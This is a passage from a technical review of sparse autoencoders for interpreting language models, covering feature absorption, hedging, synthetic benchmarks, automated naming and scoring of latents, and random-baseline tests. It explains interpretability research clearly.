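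Nobody can check every combination of latents in a realistic dictionary, because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 latents from 4,096. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore required the property only for combinations that arise from the data. They proved that if two autoencoders meet this weaker condition and have low reconstruction error, they learn nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from order and sign. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) contains a theorem about the true features themselves, which applies even when there are more features than dimensions. The theorem requires a limit on the number of features in each data point and at least as many data points as features.

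Language models may break these conditions in several ways. Features that often occur together may have strongly overlapping directions, as they did in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues when there were too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal. Reconstruction error is often substantial. The proof by Nelson and colleagues also assumes that, for any latent, two inputs can share that latent and no other. A latent for the word "short" would violate this assumption in a dictionary that also has one for "starts with S", because any two inputs that activate the "short" latent also activate the other.

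Experiments also show the limits of a single-pass encoder. Nelson and colleagues generated 768-dimensional activations from 4,096 random directions, trained each type of autoencoder several times, and measured how similar the learned directions were across runs, with 1 meaning identical. TopK autoencoders scored only 0.61, in part because they allow only positive strengths and the data contained negative ones. Allowing negative strengths raised the score to 0.94. An encoder that refines its strengths over five steps, trained with an extra penalty that favours the isometry property, reached 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, this encoder again had the lowest reconstruction error, but its directions were slightly less similar across runs than those of plain TopK (0.80 against 0.81).

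These scores measure agreement between runs, so runs that all make the same mistake would score perfectly. Absorption can be such a mistake, because it lowers the loss.

### Absorption, worked out by hand

Suppose "starts with S" has direction *u* and "short" has direction *v*, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular and each has length 1. If we ignore everything else about the tokens, the activation is *u* on a token such as "sand" and *u* + *v* on "short".

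A dictionary with separate latents for *u* and *v* rebuilds "short" by activating both at strength 1, so the L1 penalty applies to a sum of 2. Another dictionary could keep *u* but replace *v* with the merged direction (*u* + *v*)/√2, which also has length 1. It rebuilds "short" with a single latent at strength √2, or about 1.41.

| Token | Activation | Separate latents for *u* and *v* | Sum | Latents for *u* and the merged direction | Sum |
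|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | *u* | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| "short" | *u* + *v* | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens perfectly, so the merged one lowers the loss by 0.59λ every time "short" appears. *v* never appears without *u*, because "short" always starts with S. If it did, the merged dictionary would fail, because it would have to subtract *u* and strengths can't be negative. TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but their training also favors merging, because it frees one of the *k* active latents to represent something else.

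A simple encoder can do this. A detector row equal to *u* − *v* gives 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short", so the latent whose dictionary direction is exactly "starts with S" is inactive on "short", even though that word starts with S. Someone who looked only at the latent's direction, or only at examples where it is active, would not notice the problem.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested the prediction with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. The first was active on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each. When all four were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions, and the first latent switched off whenever the second feature was present. The first latent therefore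 missed a fifth of the inputs where the first feature was active, even though the dictionary was the right size and the feature directions did not overlap.

The same thing happens in real models. Chanin and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 in 2024, and asked the model for the first letters of words. One latent in layer 3 appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) But this latent was inactive on "short", and a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent had only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but was about five times as strong on that token, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that direction.

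The contribution also affected the model's spelling. Removing the "short" latent hurt the model's spelling of the word far more than removing any other latent. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the "short" latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token. The practical concern is that absorption could cause rare failures, such as a latent that seems to track deceptive behaviour but is inactive in some specific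 kind of deception.

### Splitting and hedging

Feature splitting is a milder effect of the same hierarchies. For example, a general punctuation latent can split into separate latents for commas and full stops. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". A probe that used both recognised the letter noticeably better than a probe that used either alone.

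Splitting need not mislead anyone, because the two latents together still cover the concept and each has an accurate name. With absorption, the missing cases are scattered over many latents, and a reader would have no reason to look there based on their names. Still, splitting makes it hard to say what the basic units are. Chanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary directions of the first. The second autoencoder broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

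Sparsity pressure causes absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that reconstruction error alone can also mix features. This problem, called hedging, happens when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features and some of the features are correlated.

Suppose a dictionary has only one latent for two features, *u* and *v*, which are at right angles. Feature *v* is present in a fifth of the cases where *u* is present and almost never otherwise. If the latent adds only *u* when *u* is present, the squared error is 1 in a fifth of those cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.2. If it adds *u* + 0.2*v* instead, the squared error is 0.64 in a fifth of the cases and 0.04 in the rest, for an average of 0.16. Because the error is lower, training pushes the latent toward this mixture.

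The paper argues that language models almost certainly meet both conditions, and that the mixing gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. This complicates the Matryoshka remedy for absorption, because training strongly pushes its innermost dictionary, which has only about 2,000 latents, to hedge. A larger dictionary hedges less but absorbs more.

### Correct directions, wrong strengths

Even a dictionary with the correct directions may give the wrong strengths. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mathematically analysed a simplified autoencoder with no offsets, no L1 penalty, and a decoder that is the transpose of its encoder. They assumed that the overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Under these assumptions, the true directions minimise the loss if the dictionary has at least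 as many latents as features.

The autoencoder can still get the features' strengths wrong. Suppose one feature has a dimension to itself and two others share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. With true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the opposite pair mostly cancels. The autoencoder outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent. With three features at 120 degrees to one another and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the autoencoder outputs 0.3, 0 and 0.

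Cui and colleagues proved that these errors disappear as features become extremely sparse, meaning in practice that hardly any input has more than one active feature. In that limit, if the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are features, the true directions are also the only solution. They conclude that full disentanglement is impossible at realistic levels of sparsity and people should treat sparse autoencoders as tools for approximation.

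The proofs support a narrower conclusion because they leave out the offsets and separate encoder weights that real autoencoders have, and their examples use directions that overlap far more than most pairs would in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some of the loss also happens before the autoencoder is applied. Once strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 have cancelled to 0.2, a later layer of the model that receives this activation can't recover the two original strengths either. It is debatable whether interpreters should try to recover a distinction that the model itself has lost.

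Their remedy is to change the reconstruction error. The ordinary loss treats an error in every dimension alike. The reweighted version multiplies each dimension's error by a weight γᵢ, which is smaller for dimensions where many features interfere:

L = Σ γᵢ²(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Nobody knows how much interference a real dimension has, so Cui and colleagues used variance as a proxy, assuming that cleaner dimensions vary more. In artificial data with 20 dimensions, weighting brought the estimated feature strengths closer to the true ones when many features were active at once. On Pythia-160M, the weighted autoencoders scored higher in all 12 layers on an automated test of how well a short description predicts a latent's activity. The average gain was 3.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 72 to 80 percent in most layers. This is evidence that the latents became more readable, but we don't know whether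 they came closer to the model's features, because no one has the true strengths for Pythia.

### The shapes each encoder can find

So far every feature has been a single direction. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when concepts have other shapes. They looked at the region of activation space where each latent is active. In a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, a latent is active when a dot product exceeds a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Each type of encoder builds in some assumption like this.

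| Encoder | Where a latent is active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | In pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of latents |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Distance separates concepts |

SpaDE, the group's own design, gives each latent a point in activation space and activates the latents whose points are nearest the input. The number of active latents can vary.

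In one experiment the concepts were clusters of points in a plane, some close to the origin and others further out. A straight line could separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster and at most 0.5 on an inner one, whereas SpaDE scored 1 on both. Another experiment used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so no single *k* suited all five.

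Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no type of autoencoder is best for all data, and that switching types can reveal some concepts and hide others. They name two limitations of their experiments. Distance separates the clusters by construction, which favours SpaDE, and each point belongs to only one cluster, whereas superposition involves many features being active together.

The clusters stand in for concepts that real models store in more than one dimension. The best-known example is the days of the week, which lie around a circle in some language models. A dictionary can rebuild all seven days from four latents along the positive and negative axes of the circle's plane, with up to two active at once and a total strength of up to 1.4. With seven latents, one per day, it needs only one active latent at strength 1. Because training rewards sparsity, it favours a separate latent for each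 day if there are latents to spare. Someone who reads the latents one at a time will then find "Monday" and "Tuesday" but not the circle, which shows only in the angles between the seven directions.

In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained autoencoders on artificial mixtures of rings, spheres, Möbius strips and other curved shapes, and found three outcomes. In shattering, each point on the shape gets its own latent. In compact capture, a small set of latents serves as a coordinate system for the whole shape. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents each cover a region, and the regions partly overlap. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports a similar test with 128 dimensions and 512 latents, in which compact capture worked best with about four active latents and got worse with more or fewer.

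Goodfire observed dilution in real networks. It looked for such shapes in models including Llama 3.1 8B by grouping latents that tend to be active on related inputs and examining the space that each group spans. One example is a curve for temperature, with a latent for cold weather active at one end and a latent for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't infer from either one that the model has a continuous scale. The examples show that such shapes exist and that a dictionary can help people find them, but they don't show how much of a model's activity the shapes account for.

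### A test with 3,200 known directions

Autoencoders may fail on language models because some features are curved. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, excluded this explanation from their test by generating activations that match the superposition hypothesis exactly. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, chosen independently of one another, with random positive strengths. They then trained four types of autoencoder with the correct settings for this data, 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. To measure recovery, they compared every true direction with the closest direction in the autoencoder's dictionary.

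When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet these three types explained about 67 percent of the variance. With thousands of directions to choose from in only 100 dimensions, an autoencoder can approximate an activation in many ways that are unrelated to the features that produced it. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK did better because its fixed number of active latents allows fewer of these alternatives.

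They then made the feature frequencies more realistic, with the most common features active on about 6 percent of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. TopK now recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three types recovered 7 to 9 percent. All four had an explained variance of about 0.71. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

The percentages are higher if one counts occurrences instead of features. Under the frequencies used in the test, the most common 43 percent of features account for about 99 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 8 percent account for about 55 percent. If each type found the most frequent features, TopK found nearly everything present in a typical activation, while the other types missed almost half. The TopK result is good for summarising ordinary behaviour but poor for finding rare and dangerous behaviour.

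Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest pair typically has a dot product of about 0.5. The classical theorem therefore guarantees a unique description only when one feature is active, and this test had 20 active. TopK still succeeded when the features were equally frequent, so recovery is possible far beyond the guarantee. The failures of the other types show that explained variance is not a reliable sign of recovery. Korznikov and colleagues make the same point with real activations, where autoencoders with partly frozen random weights score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures.

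### Larger artificial benchmarks

The features in that test were independent, unlike those of language. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark with correlations and hierarchies among its features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and on average 34 features are active at once. That is one active feature for every 23 dimensions, compared with one for every five in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. Most of the features belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. The standard dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because the researchers expect any dictionary for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features.

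Matryoshka autoencoders did best, but their average F1 score was only about 0.88 when each latent served as a detector for its closest feature. Probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained enough information for nearly perfect detection. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the shortfall comes from the autoencoders and their training, since every feature in the benchmark is a direction. Stronger correlations raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging.

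They also tested matching pursuit, an encoder that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed best of all the types but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery got worse, so it was using accidental overlaps between directions to improve the fit. The five-step encoder of Nelson and colleagues had a similar problem on Pythia, where it reconstructed best but gave less consistent dictionaries. Both results support Bricken and colleagues' concern about stronger algorithms.

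The rankings are less certain than the general pattern. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four autoencoders on the same benchmark and got nearly the opposite order. TopK was best, with an average similarity of 0.64 between true and learned directions at 20 active latents, and Matryoshka was worst, with 0.31. The two groups used different training settings and different measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left plain TopK out of their comparison. These differences may explain the reversal, but no one has shown this. Claims that one type of autoencoder recovers features best therefore need results from more than one set-up.

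### From artificial activations to real ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, since an autoencoder that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model. This is reasonable as long as the artificial data are no harder than real activations in some other respect, such as how many features are active per dimension. This can't be checked directly, because the number of features in a language model, their frequencies, their correlations and the depth of their hierarchies are all unknown. Benchmark designers have to guess them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the overlap between their directions is similar to what a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but nobody knows whether such a model has that many.

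Success on artificial data carries over to real models even less well. TopK recovered the artificial features almost perfectly but showed no visible advantage on Gemma 2 2B, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute the result to their simplified set-up. Real activations may also contain curved features, dense noise, or structure that no one has thought to include in artificial data.

Artificial data of this kind are also made without a model, by a program that adds up the directions, so no later layer uses the result. A benchmark can therefore test whether an autoencoder finds the directions that went into an activation, but not whether it finds what a network would use.

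## Giving latents human names: ratings by people and by language models

Training a dictionary on a real model produces numbered latents, with no list of true directions to check them against. To learn what a latent responds to, researchers read text where it is active, write a description that serves as its name, and test whether the description predicts its activity on new text. A good score is evidence that people can understand the latent, but it doesn't show that the model uses it, and even dictionaries with random parts can score well.

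### From a number to a name

People can name a few hundred latents by hand, but not millions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model instead. They ran the model under study on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and listed how strongly the latent was active on each. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, then wrote a short description of the latent from these passages. One latent was active in passages such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Llama described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Naming a million latents this way would cost about $200.

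Naming a latent requires enough examples of text that activates it. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, partly because the sampled passages were shorter than those used in training.

The words that a latent makes the model more likely to produce are a second clue to its meaning. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues multiplied a latent's direction by the output weights to approximate its effect on the probability of every possible next token. A latent active on Arabic script most increased the probability of Arabic characters and fragments of them. Sometimes the output is a better clue than the passages that activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple property in common.

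*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) looks only at each latent's output words and uses a numerical rule to decide whether they form a meaningful group. Llama 3 70B, shown only the five tokens each latent most favours, reliably reached the same decisions. This supports using the rule in place of a language model, since it takes less compute, but five output words do not show when the latent is active.

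The name also depends on which passages the language model is given. When Paulo and colleagues showed Llama only the passages that activated one latent most strongly, it described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths produced a broader name that also covered "buff" and "Buffy" and predicted the latent's activity much better. For another latent, the strongest passages produced a good name about food and leftovers, while the wider sample produced a vague one about words near prepositions and articles. On average, the wider sample produced slightly better names.

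### Scoring a name

In most tests, a second language model, the judge, predicts the latent's activity from its name alone. In simulation, the judge predicts how strong the latent is on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths. Researchers first used this test in 2023 on the names GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2's neurons. In detection, the judge only decides whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, the judge is given passages with certain tokens marked, some of them wrongly, and decides whether the marks fit the name. In a sorting test, the judge matches each passage to one of several latents, which is harder when the latents are similar.

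A detection score may not show how the judge interpreted the latent's name, as this small test illustrates. The passages below are shortened from an example that Paulo and colleagues gave their judge. The latent's name is "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". Suppose one judge takes "specifically" literally, while another accepts any football position.

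| Passage | Latent | Literal judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | active | active | active |
| Months in *The Lord of the Rings* | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington | inactive | inactive | active |
| Videos that are not eligible for ads | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Byron Bell at tackle, and a guard | active | inactive | active |

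Both judges are right about four of the five passages, so the name scores 0.8 with either judge. But the literal judge misses one of the two active passages, while the lenient judge marks an inactive passage as active.

Real tests use more passages, such as 100 active and 100 inactive ones, so guessing scores about 0.5. This balance makes names look more precise than they are, because most latents are active on less than 0.1 percent of text. Suppose a judge using a name accepts 90 percent of active passages and 10 percent of inactive ones, for a balanced score of 0.9. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, of which 100 activate the latent, the judge would accept 90 active passages and 9,990 inactive ones, so fewer than one in a hundred accepted passages would activate the latent.

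Random inactive passages are also easy to reject, since they usually have nothing to do with the name. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that adds up to 50 passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. These passages often fit a vague name. The procedure also takes active passages from every quarter of the range of activation strengths, uses separate articles for writing and testing names, and has two language models judge each other's names.

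### Early ratings by a person and by Claude

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues considered human judgment the most trustworthy measure available. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated latents and neurons from the one-layer model without knowing which was which. He examined examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength, from zero to the maximum, and scored each interval separately. The maximum score was 14 points: 3 for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the active tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted output tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific the interpretation was.

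The median interval for latents scored 12, and the group regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The gap is very large, but Jermyn was the only rater and belonged to the team that developed the method. The ratings covered 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, after the group had excluded dead latents and 292 extremely rare ones from the 4,096 latents.

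Tests with Claude agreed with the ratings. Claude named latents and neurons from examples of their activity, then used the names to predict their activity on new text. Its predictions were more accurate for latents. In another test, it used the same names to judge whether a latent or neuron made a given token more likely in the output. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, where chance is 50 percent. Although Claude still made many errors, this result links the names to something beyond the activations, because the autoencoder never sees the model's output during training.

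In 2024, Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the names given to Claude 3 Sonnet's latents fitted the text that activated them, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The researchers first chose four latents with clear meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and had Opus score about 1,000 activations of each. Nearly all the strongest activations fitted the names well. In a random sample, latents also scored higher than neurons from the previous layer. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand but did not repeat the earlier blind rating by a person.

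### Naming on a large scale

Paulo and colleagues reported much broader results, covering dictionaries of several sizes and two language models. The table gives their median scores. The neuron scores include only the 32 most active neurons on each token, which makes neurons as sparse as latents and easier to name than if all were included.

| Units that received names | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
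| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Latents with random names | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Names for latents clearly contain information, but the typical name is far from perfect. Who writes the name does not seem to be the main problem. On 100 latents, names written by people and by Llama had the same median detection score (0.74), though the people's names scored higher on simulation (0.36 against 0.29).

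People also rated how well 81 of the names described particular passages. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The tests often give different results because they measure different things. A latent named for web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Its name was good enough for recognising marked addresses, but it didn't identify which part of an address activates the latent. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

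More recent work supports using language models as judges but raises doubts about the names they write. *C²R* (2026) had three people repeat the procedure on 30 latents from Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5-mini agreed with them on 97.3 percent of the individual predictions, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74. However, *DECODE* (2026) points out that different language models often write contradictory names for the same latent, and that there is no reference answer for deciding which is right.

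*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) includes examples of what can go wrong when a language model names latents. GPT-5-mini named 36,864 latents of SmolLM2, a small open model, using the 16 passages that activated each latent most strongly. One name combines file extensions, abbreviations such as "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Either the latent is polysemantic or GPT-5-mini failed to find the pattern, and it is impossible to tell which from the name alone. Several other names mention double angle brackets, which the researchers had added to highlight the active tokens. GPT-5-mini apparently mistook them for part of the text. A detection test on unmarked passages would penalise such names.

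### Specificity and sensitivity

A name can fail because the latent has low specificity or low sensitivity for the named concept. Specificity is high if the concept is nearly always present when the latent is active, and sensitivity is high if the latent is nearly always active when the concept is present. A latent that is active on one in ten Arabic texts and nothing else is perfectly specific, but its low sensitivity would make it a poor detector of Arabic.

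A program can recognise Arabic characters, so researchers can measure exactly how well a latent tracks Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic made up only 0.13 percent of their training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which their Arabic latent was active. That share was 25 percent where the latent was barely active and 98 percent at strengths above 5. The latent also missed some Arabic, such as several occurrences of the prefix "al-", where a different latent was active. Its correlation with the program's measure of Arabic, which reflects both false activations and misses, was 0.74. The corresponding correlations were 0.80 for a DNA latent and 0.55 for a Hebrew one.

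In larger models, too, weak activations fit a latent's name less well than strong ones. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or that the latent may respond weakly to related ideas. They also suggest that the dictionary's direction may be slightly wrong, that other features may interfere, or that the name may be inaccurate in a way that shows only in weak activations.

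They worry little about the weakest activations because strong ones affect the model's behaviour most. This reasoning works well enough for explaining a large effect on an output, but less well if the latent is used as an alarm. Counting every activation would produce many false alarms, and ignoring the weak ones could miss real cases.

Names based on strong examples are often too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the dataset contains "Tom" only in that phrase, the namer will probably write "Tom". The name will then get a perfect score, because the test passages also never contain "Tom" without "Hello" before it. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn names into search patterns and compared the matches with the latents' real activity. About half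 of the names were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

A tougher test is to write new text based on the name and check whether the latent activates on it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, labels as web development instructions. Text written to match this label did not activate the latent. A better name was the programming language Dart, with a few specific terms from its code. Neuronpedia labelled another latent as third-person singular verbs, but it activated on the word "Hates" in film titles.

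In both cases the name was wrong, but a correct name could fail the same way if the latent misses cases it should cover. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separated the two problems by leaving names out. GPT-4.1-mini read 15 passages that activate a latent and wrote 10 new ones like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

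They applied this test to a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents. Most of the 1,347 latents whose names scored at least 0.9 on an automated test did well, but 82 of them (about 6 percent) responded to half or fewer of the new passages they should have covered, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer.

The new passages might have been poor imitations, so people compared some of them with the originals without knowing where each came from. They rated 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the passages that did activate it. Poor imitation can therefore explain only a small part of the failures.

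Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven types of autoencoder, including Matryoshka, and absorption is one likely cause. Average sensitivity was higher in dictionaries with more active latents per token.

These averages cover only part of each dictionary. The test left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their examples. In the dictionaries with a million latents, this excluded 79 percent of the latents. The sensitivity of rare latents, and of those that depend on long passages, remains largely unknown.

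### Dictionaries with names fixed in advance

Some methods avoid having to name latents by choosing the concepts first. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) does this for CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors in a shared space. CLIP is trained to place each image's vector close to its caption's vector, so the vector for a word can serve as a dictionary direction for images.

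Their vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, after removing near-duplicates and sexual content. CLIP's text encoder turns each entry into a vector. Images and text occupy somewhat different regions of the space, so the method subtracts the average image vector from the image and the average vocabulary vector from each word. It then looks for the strengths w, none of them negative, that minimise

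‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

Here z is the centred image vector and the columns of C are the centred word vectors. The loss has the same two parts as an L1 sparse autoencoder's. But C stays fixed, and an optimiser finds the best strengths for each image, so the method needs no training. Typical solutions use 5 to 20 words.

SpLiCE's output is readable immediately. For pictures of curly-coated retrievers, it gave "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which describe the breed fairly well. SpLiCE can also reveal patterns in a collection of images. In CIFAR100, a standard set of labelled pictures, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". A manual check found that at least 70 of the 600 images in that class showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

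SpLiCE kept much of CLIP's accuracy at matching images to class names, and did better than random or learned dictionaries of the same size. But the vectors it rebuilt were often no closer to the originals than those from a random dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing information is mostly non-semantic. Their accuracy test can't confirm this, because it compares images with words and so can't detect the loss of anything words don't express. The missing information could include visual concepts with no common name.

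Gaps in the vocabulary also cause problems. Many ImageNet classes are animal species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that common one- or two-word phrases don't describe well. Adding the class names to the vocabulary improved accuracy significantly. This fix is easy if you know which words are missing, but it doesn't help with concepts nobody thought to include.

Learned and fixed dictionaries can both be used on the same model. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compares SpLiCE, which takes its dictionary from a list of words, with DN-CBM, which learns one. CLIP has ready-made word vectors for describing images, but language models have no such set for their middle layers. The supervised alternative is to train a probe for each concept. Probes did better than sparse autoencoders in SynthSAEBench, but they can find only concepts that someone has labelled.

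In a fixed dictionary, every direction has a name before anyone uses it, but the model may not divide its information along the same lines. If an activation contains an unlisted concept, the dictionary will either describe that concept with a mixture of the nearest available names or leave it out. A learned dictionary can include concepts that nobody listed, but its names are sometimes wrong and its latents miss cases. For a known concept with good labelled examples, supervision avoids most of that uncertainty. A list of expected concepts is poorly suited to finding unexpected ones that the model represents.

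## Random baselines and repeated training runs

A good score for a latent's name means that the name predicts when the latent is active. To check whether the score is also evidence of learning, researchers can run a null test, which measures the same score in a case where there was little or nothing to learn. If students who never opened the textbook average 87 on an exam and students who studied it average 90, a mark of 90 is poor evidence that someone studied. The comparison group matters, because the 87 would be less surprising if the supposedly unprepared students had read half the book.

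### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, who ran the synthetic test with 3,200 known directions, also ran null tests on real activations. They trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU autoencoders on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens of web text and dictionaries of 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They then trained three restricted versions, none of which fixes both the encoder and the decoder. In the frozen decoder, the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and training changes only the encoder. In the frozen encoder, each latent's detector row stays random, and training changes only the thresholds and the dictionary directions. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value.

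They compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders on explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini named 200 latents and scored the names with a detection test. For sparse probing, the researchers found the single latent that best separates texts with a known property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latent strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the chosen fact and how well it preserves the others.

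The best restricted version came close to the fully trained autoencoder on every measure: 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

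Of the four figures, the probing score comes from the frozen decoder baseline and the other three come from the soft-frozen decoder baseline. The table shows each baseline separately for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents per token.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
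| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Reconstruction is much worse when the parts are truly fixed. The frozen decoder explained 57 percent of the variance, partly because the researchers drew its random directions to match the overall spread of real activations. When they drew the directions evenly from all angles, it explained only 43 percent.

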